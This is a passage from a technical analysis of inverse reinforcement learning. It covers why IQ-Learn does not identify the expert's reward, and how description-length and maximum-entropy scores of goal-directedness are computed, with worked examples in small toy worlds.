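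Without a penalty, the learned reward therefore depends on the initial Q-values. If a table of Q-values starts at zero, gradient steps on the likelihood raise one action's Q-value in each state and lower the other's by the same amount, so the two states end with the same value. The implied reward is the entangled reward, 0.5 for each step that ends in B, up to a constant. If both Q-values in B start at 1 instead, the same procedure returns the true reward up to a constant.

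### The reward that a weak penalty selects

As λ approaches zero, the likelihood dominates and the learner's policy approaches the expert's. Among the Q-functions with that policy, the penalty selects the one whose implied reward has the smallest average square. Let x = V(B) − V(A). In the two-state world, the rewards that fit the expert are

r = x·1[s=B] + 0.5(1−x)·1[s′=B] + constant,

and the true reward has x = 1. With start states drawn like successor states, whether the agent is in B now is independent of whether it is there next, and both have the same variance. The best constant makes the average reward zero, so the penalty is proportional to x² + 0.25(1−x)². This is smallest at x = 0.2, which gives

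r = 0.2·1[s=B] + 0.4·1[s′=B] − 0.373.

The true reward, shifted to an average of zero, would have a penalty five times as large. A squared penalty is smaller for several small rewards than for one large one, so minimising it splits the reward for being in B between two consecutive steps. The resulting reward is also the least-squares reward from the second section, up to a constant.

The table compares the true reward with the rewards selected by a vanishing penalty and by a penalty of r²/4. The last row shows the result of storing each reward by state and action, swapping the effects of the two actions, and running the soft-optimal planner again.

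| | True reward | Vanishing penalty | Penalty r²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in A | 0 | −0.373 | −0.270 |
| Moving from A | 0 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| Staying in B | 1 | 0.227 | 0.162 |
| Moving from B | 1 | −0.173 | −0.123 |
| Probability of going to B | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.59 |
| The same after the swap | 0.622 | 0.426 | 0.45 |

Under both penalties, moving from A ranks above moving from B, although the expert earns 0 for moving from A and 1 for moving from B. The stronger penalty also makes the learner more random than the expert.

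For a given learner, the reward that maximises the penalised objective is (1 − ρ/ρ_E)/(2λ), where ρ and ρ_E are the learner's and the expert's visits to a state-action pair. Like GAIL's log-odds, this reward compares visits, but it doesn't disappear as imitation improves, because the difference in visits shrinks in proportion to λ and is then divided by λ.

Settings used in practice are close to the limit where the penalty vanishes. Garg and colleagues often used an entropy weight of 0.01. After all rewards are rescaled, this is equivalent to an entropy weight of 1 with a penalty one hundredth as strong.

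The selected reward also depends on the start states, because the penalty weights each pair by how often the expert visits it. If the expert always starts in A, the coefficients become 0.215 and 0.392 instead of 0.2 and 0.4, even though the expert's preferences and policy are the same.

### Three ways to carry the reward through the action swap

If the reward is stored by state and action, an agent that plans on the selected reward after the swap goes to B with probability 0.426. This is better than the 0.378 of an agent with the entangled reward, but worse than choosing at random. The learner has credited the action "move" in A with a reward of 0.4 that the expert gets for arriving in B.

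Garg and colleagues instead recover a reward for each transition, r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′). An agent that plans on this reward in a new environment repeats its old action probabilities, whatever the new dynamics are. The old Q solves the new soft Bellman equation, because adding γE[V(s′)] to the expected reward gives Q(s,a) again. Using the actual next state therefore doesn't solve the problem, even though shaping on the actual next state is harmless under any dynamics. In the two-state world, the agent goes to B after the swap with probability 0.378 under a vanishing penalty and 0.41 under the penalty r²/4.

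Only the version written in terms of s and s′, with 0.4 for arriving in B, gives the correct 0.622. IQ-Learn doesn't produce that version, because Q attaches the preference for a destination to the action that used to lead there. To write it, an analyst would have to know that the expert values the destination and not the action. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics and cannot simply be transferred to a changed environment.

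### In what sense the solution is unique

The original paper repeatedly refers to a unique solution. Garg and colleagues prove that each Q implies one reward and that a strongly convex penalty gives the penalised problem one solution, but they don't prove that this solution is the expert's reward. Their results are therefore compatible with Kang's conclusion that IQ-Learn does not identify the reward. In the two-state world, the unique solution under a vanishing penalty has x = 0.2, while the expert has x = 1. Kang calls the selection of a solution by the penalty "a penalty preference rather than statistical identification".

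Some of the paper's uniqueness claims are also too strong. One proposition claims a unique Q-function for any convex penalty, and the text later infers a unique maximum from concavity. But a concave function can reach its maximum at more than one point, as the unpenalised likelihood does. Another of the paper's regularisers, which restricts rewards to a fixed range and applies no penalty within it, also allows ties. If the range is −0.5 to 0.5, the true reward and the entangled reward both fit after a constant shift, and the objective has the same value for both.

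Even the squared penalty applies only to pairs that the expert visits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that all soft-optimal policies in an environment have the same unreachable pairs, so with exact expectations this gap doesn't affect behaviour. But a finite set of expert data also omits many reachable pairs, and the penalty doesn't apply to those either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* estimates the policy first and applies its normalisation afterwards, so it doesn't rely on a penalty.

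### State-only rewards are hard to impose through Q

If an analyst believes that the expert's reward depends only on the state, AIRL can restrict the search to such rewards by giving g only the state as input. Restricting Q in the same way would not work, because a Q-function that ignored the action would make every action equally likely. A state-only reward instead requires Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] to be the same for every action in s. This gives one nonlinear equation for each action beyond the first, and together these equations link the Q-values in s to those in all its successors. In the two-state world, both Q(A, move) − Q(A, stay) and Q(B, stay) − Q(B, move) would have to equal 0.5(V(B) − V(A)).

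Garg and colleagues propose a different objective for this case, which keeps the expert's recorded states but replaces the recorded actions with actions drawn from the learner's current policy. At a fixed point, the implied reward depends only on how often the expert and the learner visit each state. In the two-state world with a vanishing penalty, only a reward difference of 1 makes those visit frequencies match, so the fixed point has the true reward up to a constant.

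The drawback is that the method no longer uses the expert's actions, so its objective is no longer their likelihood. The learner's policy also appears in the data term while Q changes. Garg and colleagues prove steady improvement only for an idealised version that solves each intermediate problem completely. Their tests gave mixed results. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the variant scored 2,507 with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten, close to the expert's 3,533. On LunarLander, a landing task, it scored 20 and 220.

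In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found that this variant performed poorly on standard robot tasks. They tried two implementations without expert actions, and one failed to converge in any environment. They got better results by training a model to predict the expert's actions from consecutive states.

### The reward needs an average over next states

Recovering r(s,a) requires information about the dynamics, even when the Q-function is exact. In an example where "move" fails half the time, V(B) − V(A) is 1.333 under the true reward. The true reward for moving from A is 0, but Q(s,a) − γV(s′) gives −0.333 when the move succeeds and 0.333 when it fails. These values average to the correct reward, but a single successful transition makes the move look penalized.

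An analyst can compute the average of V(s′) over next states from a transition model, estimate it from repeated samples of the same state and action, or fit a regression for V(s′), as some estimators based on an anchor action do. *DO-IQS* (2025) applies inverse Q-learning to problems where an agent decides when to stop a process, and its reward formula contains the same average. It says the method recovers the Q-function that corresponds to the expert's behaviour, although many Q-functions correspond to that behaviour.

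Random transitions also distort the penalty during training. Kang shows that squaring a one-sample estimate adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the intended square. This extra term depends on Q, and more data does not remove it. In the two-state world where moves can fail, with a vanishing penalty, the term lowers the selected difference V(B) − V(A) from 0.133 to 0.111. The true difference is 1.333, so in this example the choice of penalty causes far more error than the sampling.

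### What the reward correlations measure

Garg and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the rewards built into their test environments. The Pearson correlation was 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on the HalfCheetah robot and 0.67 on the video game Pong. For Hopper, they used 10 expert demonstrations and compared total rewards per episode. GAIL reached 0.90 on Hopper, and SQIL, a method related to IQ-Learn that assigns fixed rewards to expert and learner data, reached 0.72.

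A correlation of 0.99 between episode totals means that the learned reward ranks whole episodes almost as the environment does, which is useful for comparing behaviour in the same environment. But totals don't show how the reward is spread over steps. Summing the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) over an episode leaves values of Φ at the first and last states and a remainder with weight 1−γ, which is only 1 per cent at γ = 0.99.

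The effect is large even in the two-state world, where γ is 0.5. Let the expert generate episodes of 100 steps, with start states drawn like successor states, and correlate each learned reward with the true one:

| Learned reward | Correlation over single steps | Correlation over episode totals |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by a vanishing penalty | 0.447 | 0.996 |
| Entangled reward | 0 | 0.990 |

The entangled reward leads an agent away from B after the action swap, yet its episode totals correlate at 0.99 with the true ones. The correlation is high because both totals include nearly every visit to B, credited one step apart.

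Episode length can also raise the correlation. CartPole gives 1 point for every step, so single-step rewards have no variance and the reported 0.99 must be a correlation between episode totals. Any roughly constant, positive learned reward would produce a high correlation there, because longer episodes have higher totals. GAIL's correlation of 0.90 on Hopper supports this caution, since its discriminator does not recover a reward in the classical sense.

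Garg and colleagues also compared IQ-Learn with classical maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in a small grid world. The two methods returned very similar rewards, and IQ-Learn was more than three times faster because it didn't repeatedly compute soft values. This is good evidence that removing the planning loop saves time without changing the learned reward much in that grid. The similarity isn't evidence that either method found the expert's reward, unless the classical method had enough restrictions to identify it. Training a new agent on the learned reward under changed dynamics, as Fu and colleagues did for AIRL, would test this more directly.

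### Penalties as reward targets

The derivation of IQ-Learn penalises rewards only on the expert's transitions. On continuous control tasks, Garg and colleagues also penalised the learner's transitions to make training more stable. Al-Hafez and colleagues worked out what this change does. With half the penalty on each set of data, the best reward for a given learner is

r(s,a) = (1/λ)(ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a))/(ρ_E(s,a) + ρ(s,a)).

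When the penalty covers both expert and learner data, the implied reward always lies between −1/λ and 1/λ, whereas a penalty on expert data alone allows very negative rewards where the learner goes much more often than the expert. Apart from the entropy term, training Q with this penalty is provably the same as fitting the implied reward to fixed targets of 1/λ on expert transitions and −1/λ on the learner's. Doubling λ therefore halves the targets and changes the scale of Q.

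The expert's good and bad choices get the same target. Moving to B and moving to A both get 1/λ when the expert does them, so only their relative frequency in the two datasets can distinguish them. As λ approaches zero, the learner's visits converge to the expert's, and both versions of the penalty select the same reward.

The new penalty also depends on the learner's policy, so the softmax of Q is no longer the exact solution of the inner problem. Al-Hafez and colleagues derive a correction, but it had little effect in their experiments. Replacing the estimated values of expert actions with one fixed target, 1/(λ(1−γ)), improved performance much more. They acknowledge that this biases the method towards expert data and is not equivalent to the original problem. It also makes the Q-function harder to interpret as a measure of the expert's preferences, since every expert action has the same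 target value.

When episodes can end, adding a constant to every reward affects whether the agent prefers to continue. IQ-Learn gives terminal states a value of zero, which can make ending the episode look better than it should. Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this on a point mass that had to reach a goal without entering a region that ended the episode. The IQ-Learn agent did not reach the goal consistently. When they gave terminal states the value of receiving the fixed target forever, the agent succeeded. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ for fast drone flight from camera images, with the handling of terminal states as a main focus.

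*RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) replaces the fixed targets with two adjustable ones, one for expert data and one for learner data, each of which moves towards the average implied reward on its data. It also learns the distribution of returns instead of only the average. On the humanoid with three demonstrations, it was the only method tested that reached expert level, although that comparison plots only the best quarter of episode returns. With ten demonstrations, the rewards on expert and learner data settled around steady values on tasks such as HalfCheetah and Ant. Karimi and Ebadzadeh compare this to a discriminator that can no longer distinguish expert data from learner data. In the two-state world, once the learner matches the expert, adjustable targets penalise only the variance of the reward. They would still select the coefficients 0.2 and 0.4 but leave the constant undetermined.

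## What must a description-length score of goal-directedness compute?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in treating something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because we still have to explain why its path is a parabola. Describing a goal is more useful for the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network can play well without searching ahead, so a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is only four words. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short.

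A description-length score makes this comparison in bits. It rates a system as goal-directed to the extent that describing its behaviour as the pursuit of a given goal takes fewer bits than listing its responses.

### The two-part code

If a model gives the observed actions probability P, an ideal code can record them in −log₂ P bits, so better predictions make for shorter records. Whoever reads the record also has to know which model to use. A two-part code therefore states a hypothesis first and then the actions given that hypothesis:

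goal account = min over r of [ bits to state r − log₂ P(actions | planner, r) ]

direct account = min over π of [ bits to state π − log₂ π(actions) ]

score = direct account − goal account.

The probability in the first line is the reward likelihood, so a search for the best goal has to run the planner on every reward it considers. The second line needs no planner. Both accounts should also give a shorter description than a uniform code, which assigns every action the same probability and states no hypothesis. If neither does, they have not captured any pattern in the record.

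### A world with sixteen states

Suppose a world has 16 states and 16 buttons. From any state, each button leads to a different one of the 16 states, so the agent can reach any other state in one step or stay where it is. The buttons' destinations are shuffled separately for each state, so button 3 may lead to state 7 from one state and to state 12 from another. The agent receives a reward of 5 for every step it spends in one state, the goal, and 0 in the others. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent is soft-optimal.

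All states offer the same destinations, so the soft value of the goal is exactly 5 higher than that of any other state. Going to the goal therefore has a Q-value 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 higher than going anywhere else, and the agent goes there with probability e^4.5/(e^4.5 + 15) = 0.857. Recording a move to the goal costs 0.22 bits and recording any other move costs 6.71, which averages 1.15 bits per step. Over 100 steps, the three codes compare as follows:

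| Account | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 4 for the state, 8 for the size of the reward | 115 | 127 |
| Policy table | 64 for the favourite button in each state, 8 for its probability | 115 | 187 |
| Uniform | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The goal and the table give identical predictions, so the score of 60 bits comes entirely from naming one destination instead of 16 buttons, and it stays at 60 however long the record gets. On average, the goal description becomes shorter than the uniform code at the fifth step, while the table takes 26 steps. Naming the wrong goal state, with the same reward, would take about 677 bits, far more than assuming no goal.

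These totals depend on what information each coder can use without encoding it. The goal coder is given the wiring, which specifies where every button leads from each state. Encoding the wiring would take log₂ 16! = 44.25 bits per state, or 708 bits in all, and would bring the goal account to 835 bits. There is a case for leaving it out of the total, because the wiring is a fact about the world that an observer can check without watching the agent. But the direct coder isn't given the wiring. If it were, "press whichever button leads to state 7" would also take 12 bits, and the score would be zero. The score would also be zero without the shuffle, since the same button would lead to the goal from every state.

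The example also assumes that the sender and receiver agreed in advance on γ and the soft-optimal planner. The 8 bits allow 256 reward sizes, such as the multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 25.5. The receiver decodes each action before seeing the next state, because the next state would reveal the action.

The policy table is not the best direct code for such a short record, either. The agent spends most of its time in the goal state and visits each of the others about once, so a code can list the favourite button for the goal state alone and treat the agent's choices elsewhere as uniform. This takes about 174 bits, which lowers the score to 47. A score computed against an inefficient direct code overstates how goal-directed the agent is, and we generally can't prove that a direct code is the shortest possible.

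A short description of an agent's behaviour is not enough to show that the agent is goal-directed. One agent presses button 3 with probability 0.857 in every state. "It likes pressing button 3" and "it presses button 3" both take 127 bits, so the score is zero even though the behaviour is very simple. An agent with an unrelated favourite button in each state also scores zero, because a reward for pressing each favourite reproduces its behaviour but needs 16 entries, as many as the table.

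Describing an agent by its goal saves more bits when the same agent acts in several worlds. Suppose we shuffle the buttons four times and record 100 steps in each of the five worlds. The goal account includes the goal only once and takes 587 bits in total, whereas the direct account needs a new table for each world and takes 903. Similarly, "reach the exit" stays the same length however large a maze grows, while a table gains a row for every new square.

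### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare the two kinds of account by averaging over hypotheses instead of picking the best one. Their devices map past observations and actions directly to the next action, and their agents combine a goal with a planner. In the general theory, a hypothesis of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ. The code length of such a weighted average never exceeds that of the best two-part code, because the average includes that code's hypothesis. Agents and devices each have a prior probability of one half, so the difference between their code lengths is the logarithm of the posterior odds that the system is an agent.

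In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each an equally weighted candidate goal. The planner picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise errs uniformly, and the method averages over all values of ε. A device responds to what is directly ahead and to its own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 3 × 10^14 possible rule tables.

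The method does plan, but only once for each of its four candidate goals. Changing ε doesn't change which actions are best, so it requires no new planning. With a soft-optimal planner, each new reward size would require planning again.

Converted from the natural units of the paper into bits, the code lengths are:

| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
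| Turning at each wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To the blue balloon by a detour | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The agent account is shorter than the device account in the expected cases. It is shorter even for the detour, in which the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. For the trajectory that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t+1). Without goal switching, the agent account takes 132.9 bits and the device account is shorter.

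The last row shows a weakness of comparing only two classes. A uniform code would record 100 random moves in 200 bits, so neither account captures a pattern, yet the method gives a 92 per cent probability that the system is a device. The experiments are also more like illustrations than tests, because the experimenters drew the trajectories and chose the four goals themselves.

### Direct accounts that contain a planner

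The direct coder in these examples can only produce tables of responses. Measuring the direct account by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, removes this restriction. The shortest program for a policy may itself consist of a planner and a goal, so the direct account can be longer than the goal account by at most the length of a planning program. The score cannot exceed that fixed length, however complicated the behaviour is.

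Orseau and colleagues run into this problem in their general theory and suggest penalizing devices for computation time as well as length. This creates the opposite problem, because their agents are still not penalized for planning, so any device could be classified as an agent rewarded for doing what the device does. To compensate, they propose counting the length of each goal twice. In the 16-state world, this raises the goal account from 127 to 139 bits, still well below the table's 187. The agent that always presses button 3 is now classified as a device, because its device description takes 127 bits and its goal description takes 139. The correction works here, but the theory gives no reason to prefer a factor of two.

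Vanessa Kosoy's definitions deal with the problem by comparing the goal with every policy that achieves it equally well. One version measures complexity as a weighted sum of program length, memory use and the logarithms of running times. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function and a prior over environments such that

complexity of any policy that does at least as well ≥ complexity of the utility function + cost of the prior + g.

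A utility function that rewards a policy for doing exactly what it already does is about as complex as the policy, so it gives a g near zero. The score is high when a goal is easy to state but hard to achieve. It measures competence more than predictability, since simple policies can do just as well as an agent that pursues its goal clumsily. The agent's assumptions about its environment also count against the score, and a prior that is certain of one particular world is penalized very heavily. Knowledge of the wiring in the 16-state example would therefore lower the score.

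Another version of Kosoy's measure uses plain Kolmogorov complexity. It avoids the fixed limit because it allows a prior that no program can compute, and there may be no computable policy that performs as well as an optimal policy for such a prior. Neither version comes with an algorithm or experiments. Xu and Rivera (2024) state in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that computing Kosoy's measure means maximising over all utility functions and all universal Turing machines. Planning for every candidate would be only part of that computation.

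### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the charge for stating the goal. They take a utility function U, multiply it by a number β, and compute the soft-optimal policy π_β for the result. The β that best predicts the agent gives the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG):

MEG = max over β of the expected sum of [ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|) ] over the agent's decisions,

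where |A| is the number of actions. This is the saving over a uniform code. If a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8 when it can go left or right, its MEG for cheese is 0.19 natural units, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes there scores 0.69, or one bit.

Doubling all utilities doesn't change the score, because β absorbs the scale, whereas it would change the score if one planned on the stated utility. β may also be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and note that putting a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance would distinguish the two. An agent that cannot affect the utility scores zero.

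In the 16-state world, MEG is about 285 bits over 100 steps, and the two-part score is 60 bits. MEG grows by 2.85 bits with each further step because it measures the evidence against random behaviour. The two-part score levels off because a policy table predicts the agent equally well.

Without a penalty on complexity, some other restriction must exclude contrived goals. Suppose an agent visits the 16 states in a fixed cycle, following this habit with probability 0.857. If the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, this agent also scores 285 bits. If it can depend only on the state, the score is zero, because any such function implies the same preferred destinations from every state. MacDermott and colleagues restrict the utility function in this second way and mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. The result then depends heavily on which variables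 the utility function can use. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables carries all of an agent's influence on some outcome, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. An analyst who looks only for the highest score will therefore tend to find nearby goals rather than distant ones.

Computing MEG requires the full inner planning loop. For a known utility function, the algorithm runs soft value iteration, compares the agent's expected utility with that of π_β, adjusts β and repeats. If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts the function's parameters and plans again after every adjustment. It must also run policies in the environment, so a fixed record of behaviour isn't enough.

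MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent tries to reach a goal and avoid a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. In one experiment they extended the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy at each size. With the true reward as the utility function, MEG was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 natural units. They interpret the decline as showing that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, although the fourth value is higher than the third.

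When a neural network was used to search for the best utility function over states, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the true goal did. For the one-square goal, the search averaged 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. The maximum over many functions should be at least as high as the score for any one of them, so the search probably missed the best function, and the method guarantees only a lower bound on the maximum.

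A second experiment replaced some of the agent's choices with random ones. With 10 per cent random choices, MEG was only 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 for the best utility function the network found. The true reward probably scored low because the planner is soft-optimal, and a soft-optimal agent rarely makes mistakes that lose much utility. Random moves next to a cliff can lose a great deal, so the planner can match the agent's low utility only by giving the goal very little weight. The planner that Orseau and colleagues use allows for exactly this kind of random error. A score can therefore change a lot with the assumed form of the mistakes, even if the goal and the behaviour stay the same.

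### Training a classifier on solved policies

Xu and Rivera try to do the planning once and reuse it. They draw random reward functions, solve for the optimal policies, and train a classifier to distinguish these from policies drawn at random. Their measure is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | draw a reward, then plan) / P(π | draw a policy directly),

and they obtain it from the classifier's output, as the odds that the policy came from planning. To favour simple goals, they can draw sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few places.

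The logarithm of G is a difference in description length. If every policy table is equally likely, each deterministic policy in the 16-state world has probability 2^−64. If the goal is instead a state chosen at random and the agent plans to reach it, the policy that always heads for state 7 has probability 2^−4. The base-2 logarithm of G is therefore 64 − 4 = 60, the same as the two-part score.

For their first test, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random worlds with 10 states and four actions, solved half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which policies from planning did less often. Those policies also tended to keep more states within reach. A neural network did barely better than logistic regression on such hand-picked features.

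This clue may not work in other worlds. In the 16-state world, the goal-seeking policy stays put in one state, the goal, but a random policy also stays put in one state on average. A classifier removes the need for planning only if the new policies and worlds resemble those it learned from.

They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a training signal from one random token per text, from ten, or from all of them. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations correctly ranked the models by how sparse their training signal was, even on a second set of problems. This shows that the training signal leaves detectable traces, but without an independent measure of goals, the experiment can't show that the sparsely trained models had them.

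### If the planner is unknown too

All these scores assume a planner. Mistakes by people are often systematic, so an observer might want to infer the planner along with the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle the matter. They treat a planner as any function that turns a reward into a policy, and they call a planner and a reward compatible if together they produce the observed policy. Three degenerate pairs are always compatible:

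- a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero
- a greedy planner that considers only the next reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does
- a planner that minimises the next reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does.

The proof that the three degenerate pairs are simple has two steps. The first runs the planner from the shortest compatible pair on that pair's reward, which produces the policy. The second builds any of the three degenerate pairs from that policy. Both steps need only a short program in any reasonable language, so each degenerate pair is at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair.

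The same holds for a pair with both signs reversed. A planner that maximises and a reward of 5 for state 7 predict the same actions as a planner that minimises and a reward of −5, and the two descriptions are about equally long. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity, though it does help when the planner is known and only the reward is ambiguous.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the intended explanation of human behaviour is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this claim with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, but they state it as a conjecture and prove only that the degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour.

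One reply is that this near-tie may arise because the shortest program for a degenerate pair runs the intended planner on the intended reward and then hides the result inside a new planner. In that case the goal still compresses the behaviour. If the degenerate pair had to store the policy as a table, it would need 60 more bits in the 16-state world. But this reply works only if goals and planning appear in the shortest program for human behaviour, which the conjecture gives some reason to doubt.

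Another reply is that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, and the same trick yields a "law" that ignores the initial conditions and outputs the whole history. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison is imperfect, though, because all these pairs make the same predictions, which is enough for much of physics, but someone who wants to help a person also needs to know which part is the reward, since acting on the reversed reward would be disastrous.

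A score of goal-directedness needs less than that. Fixing the planner in advance rules out the planner that ignores the reward and the one that minimises it. The greedy planner's reward becomes a reward for habits, which takes as long to describe as a policy table and scores zero. But fixing the planner is what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, which no observation of the agent can justify.

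The data may barely distinguish between even ordinary alternatives. Rust's records, for example, favoured a far-sighted planner over a myopic one by only 3.3 bits.

### Can such a score be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each one measures how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their objections target MEG. In one example, a mouse in a grid without cheese can't be told apart from one that is looking for cheese, and in another, every path leads into the same black hole. MEG is zero in both cases because all policies achieve the same utility. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. It seems more natural to interpret the zero as a lack of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues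 do with low scores.

Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry, and the same behaviour can fit all three. A penalty for description length gives a partial answer that MEG lacks. "State 7 on weekdays" takes more bits than "state 7", so it scores better only if it better predicts what the agent does on weekends. But the number of bits depends on the language used to describe the goal. State 7 takes 4 bits in a language that lists 16 states, and would take more in one that described each state by its physical details. The lengths assigned by two languages can differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may exceed the 60 bits at issue here.

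They also point out that the models behind such scores assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't react strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to anticipate the other. Planning then becomes a game, and the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A single-agent planner could treat the other mouse's behaviour as part of the dynamics, but its predictions would fail as soon as the other mouse adapted.

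Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, but allow that the failure may lie with the classifiers. The experiment doesn't bear on scores computed from behaviour.

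Orseau and colleagues largely accept the main point, since they describe their probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures if users state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Two observers with the same record will compute the same score once they fix the same reward language, planner, dynamics and permitted direct codes.

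## Why can the outputs of these methods not be entered into such a score directly?

The goal account of a two-part code counts the bits needed to state a reward plus the bits needed to record the actions, given that reward and a planner. GAIL, AIRL and IQ-Learn each return a policy and something that resembles a reward, but these outputs cannot be used directly to calculate the two terms. The table compares what each method returns with what the goal account needs.

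| What the goal account needs | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward | log-odds, constant at a perfect match | the reward part g, or the whole score f | Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] |
| A code for that reward | none | none | none |
| A probability for the actions | from the learner's policy | from the learner's policy | from the softmax of Q |
| A planner that turns the reward into that policy | no | no, but planning on f would return the policy at an exact equilibrium | no, but planning would return the policy if the average over next states is exact |

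The first and last rows follow from Kang's derivations. The bit counts below and the application of those rows to a description-length score are inferences, not published results.

### Which probabilities the methods supply

All three methods produce a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, so the likelihood of a record under that policy is easy to compute. With continuous actions, the policy gives a density, and the number of bits needed to encode a record depends on how finely the code rounds each action. The comparison between the goal account and the direct account is still fair as long as both round actions in the same way.

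A reward likelihood is harder to get because none of the methods runs a planner on the reward it returns. This matters a great deal for GAIL. Suppose the learner matches the expert in the previous section's 16-state world, where the agent heads for state 7 with probability 0.857. The discriminator's reward is then constant, so a planner using it would choose at random. Recording 100 steps would take 400 bits under the planner's policy, compared with 115 under the learner's own.

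IQ-Learn is a special case because its Q solves the soft Bellman equation for the reward computed from Q. Planning with that reward would return the policy the method already has, so the two likelihoods are equal. The same is true of AIRL's score f at an exact equilibrium, where f is the log-probability of the expert's action.

We can learn very little about goals from this equality, because every policy that gives all actions nonzero probability has a reward of this kind. The data term is just as good for an agent with 16 unrelated habits as for one that wants to be in state 7, so any difference in their scores must come from the bits used to state the reward.

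The equality also holds only for the exact reward. To state a reward in few bits, an analyst has to round it or replace it with a simpler function. If this changes each reward by at most ε, the log-probabilities can change by as much as 2ε/(1−γ), because errors accumulate over the planning horizon. For rewards rounded to the nearest 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10 nats, or about 14 bits, per action. The actual change is probably much smaller in most cases, but the analyst has to run the planner to find out.

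### Putting the policy likelihood in the reward's place

Suppose the analyst skips the planner and adds the length of GAIL's reward to the bits needed to encode the actions under the learner's policy. At a perfect match, the reward is constant and takes no bits, and the actions take 115. This total is less than the 127 bits of the true goal account, although a constant reward specifies no goal. Subtracting it from the policy table's 187 bits gives a score of 72 instead of 60. An agent with an unrelated favourite button in every state would also score 72, but its correct score is zero.

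The 72 bits are the length of the policy's description, which the analyst has left out. With a larger policy network the error can be much larger, because a network that memorises the record gives it a probability close to 1, and the data term falls almost to zero. If the analyst does add the bits for the policy, the goal account becomes the direct account plus the length of a reward that plays no part in the prediction, so the score can never be positive.

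In effect, this analyst has chosen the planner that ignores its reward, one of Mindermann and Armstrong's degenerate cases. They point out that limiting only the reward's complexity would not exclude this case, because its reward is zero, the simplest possible reward.

### One shaping class, many code lengths

If the analyst runs the planner, it makes the same predictions from every reward in a shaping class, so the actions take 115 bits whichever reward is used, apart from rounding. But the rewards can differ enormously in code length. The table gives total code lengths in the 16-state world, with 4 bits to name a state or a button and 8 bits for each nonzero number. In the middle column, the code has to list rewards by state and button, unless they depend only on the state. In the last column, it may also refer to the state that a button leads to.

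| Reward | Listed by state and button | With references to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, 5 in state 7 | 127 | 127 |
| Soft advantage | 195 | 135 |
| IQ-Learn's reward under a vanishing penalty | 215 | 143 |
| True reward shaped by 16 arbitrary numbers | 2,163 | 255 |

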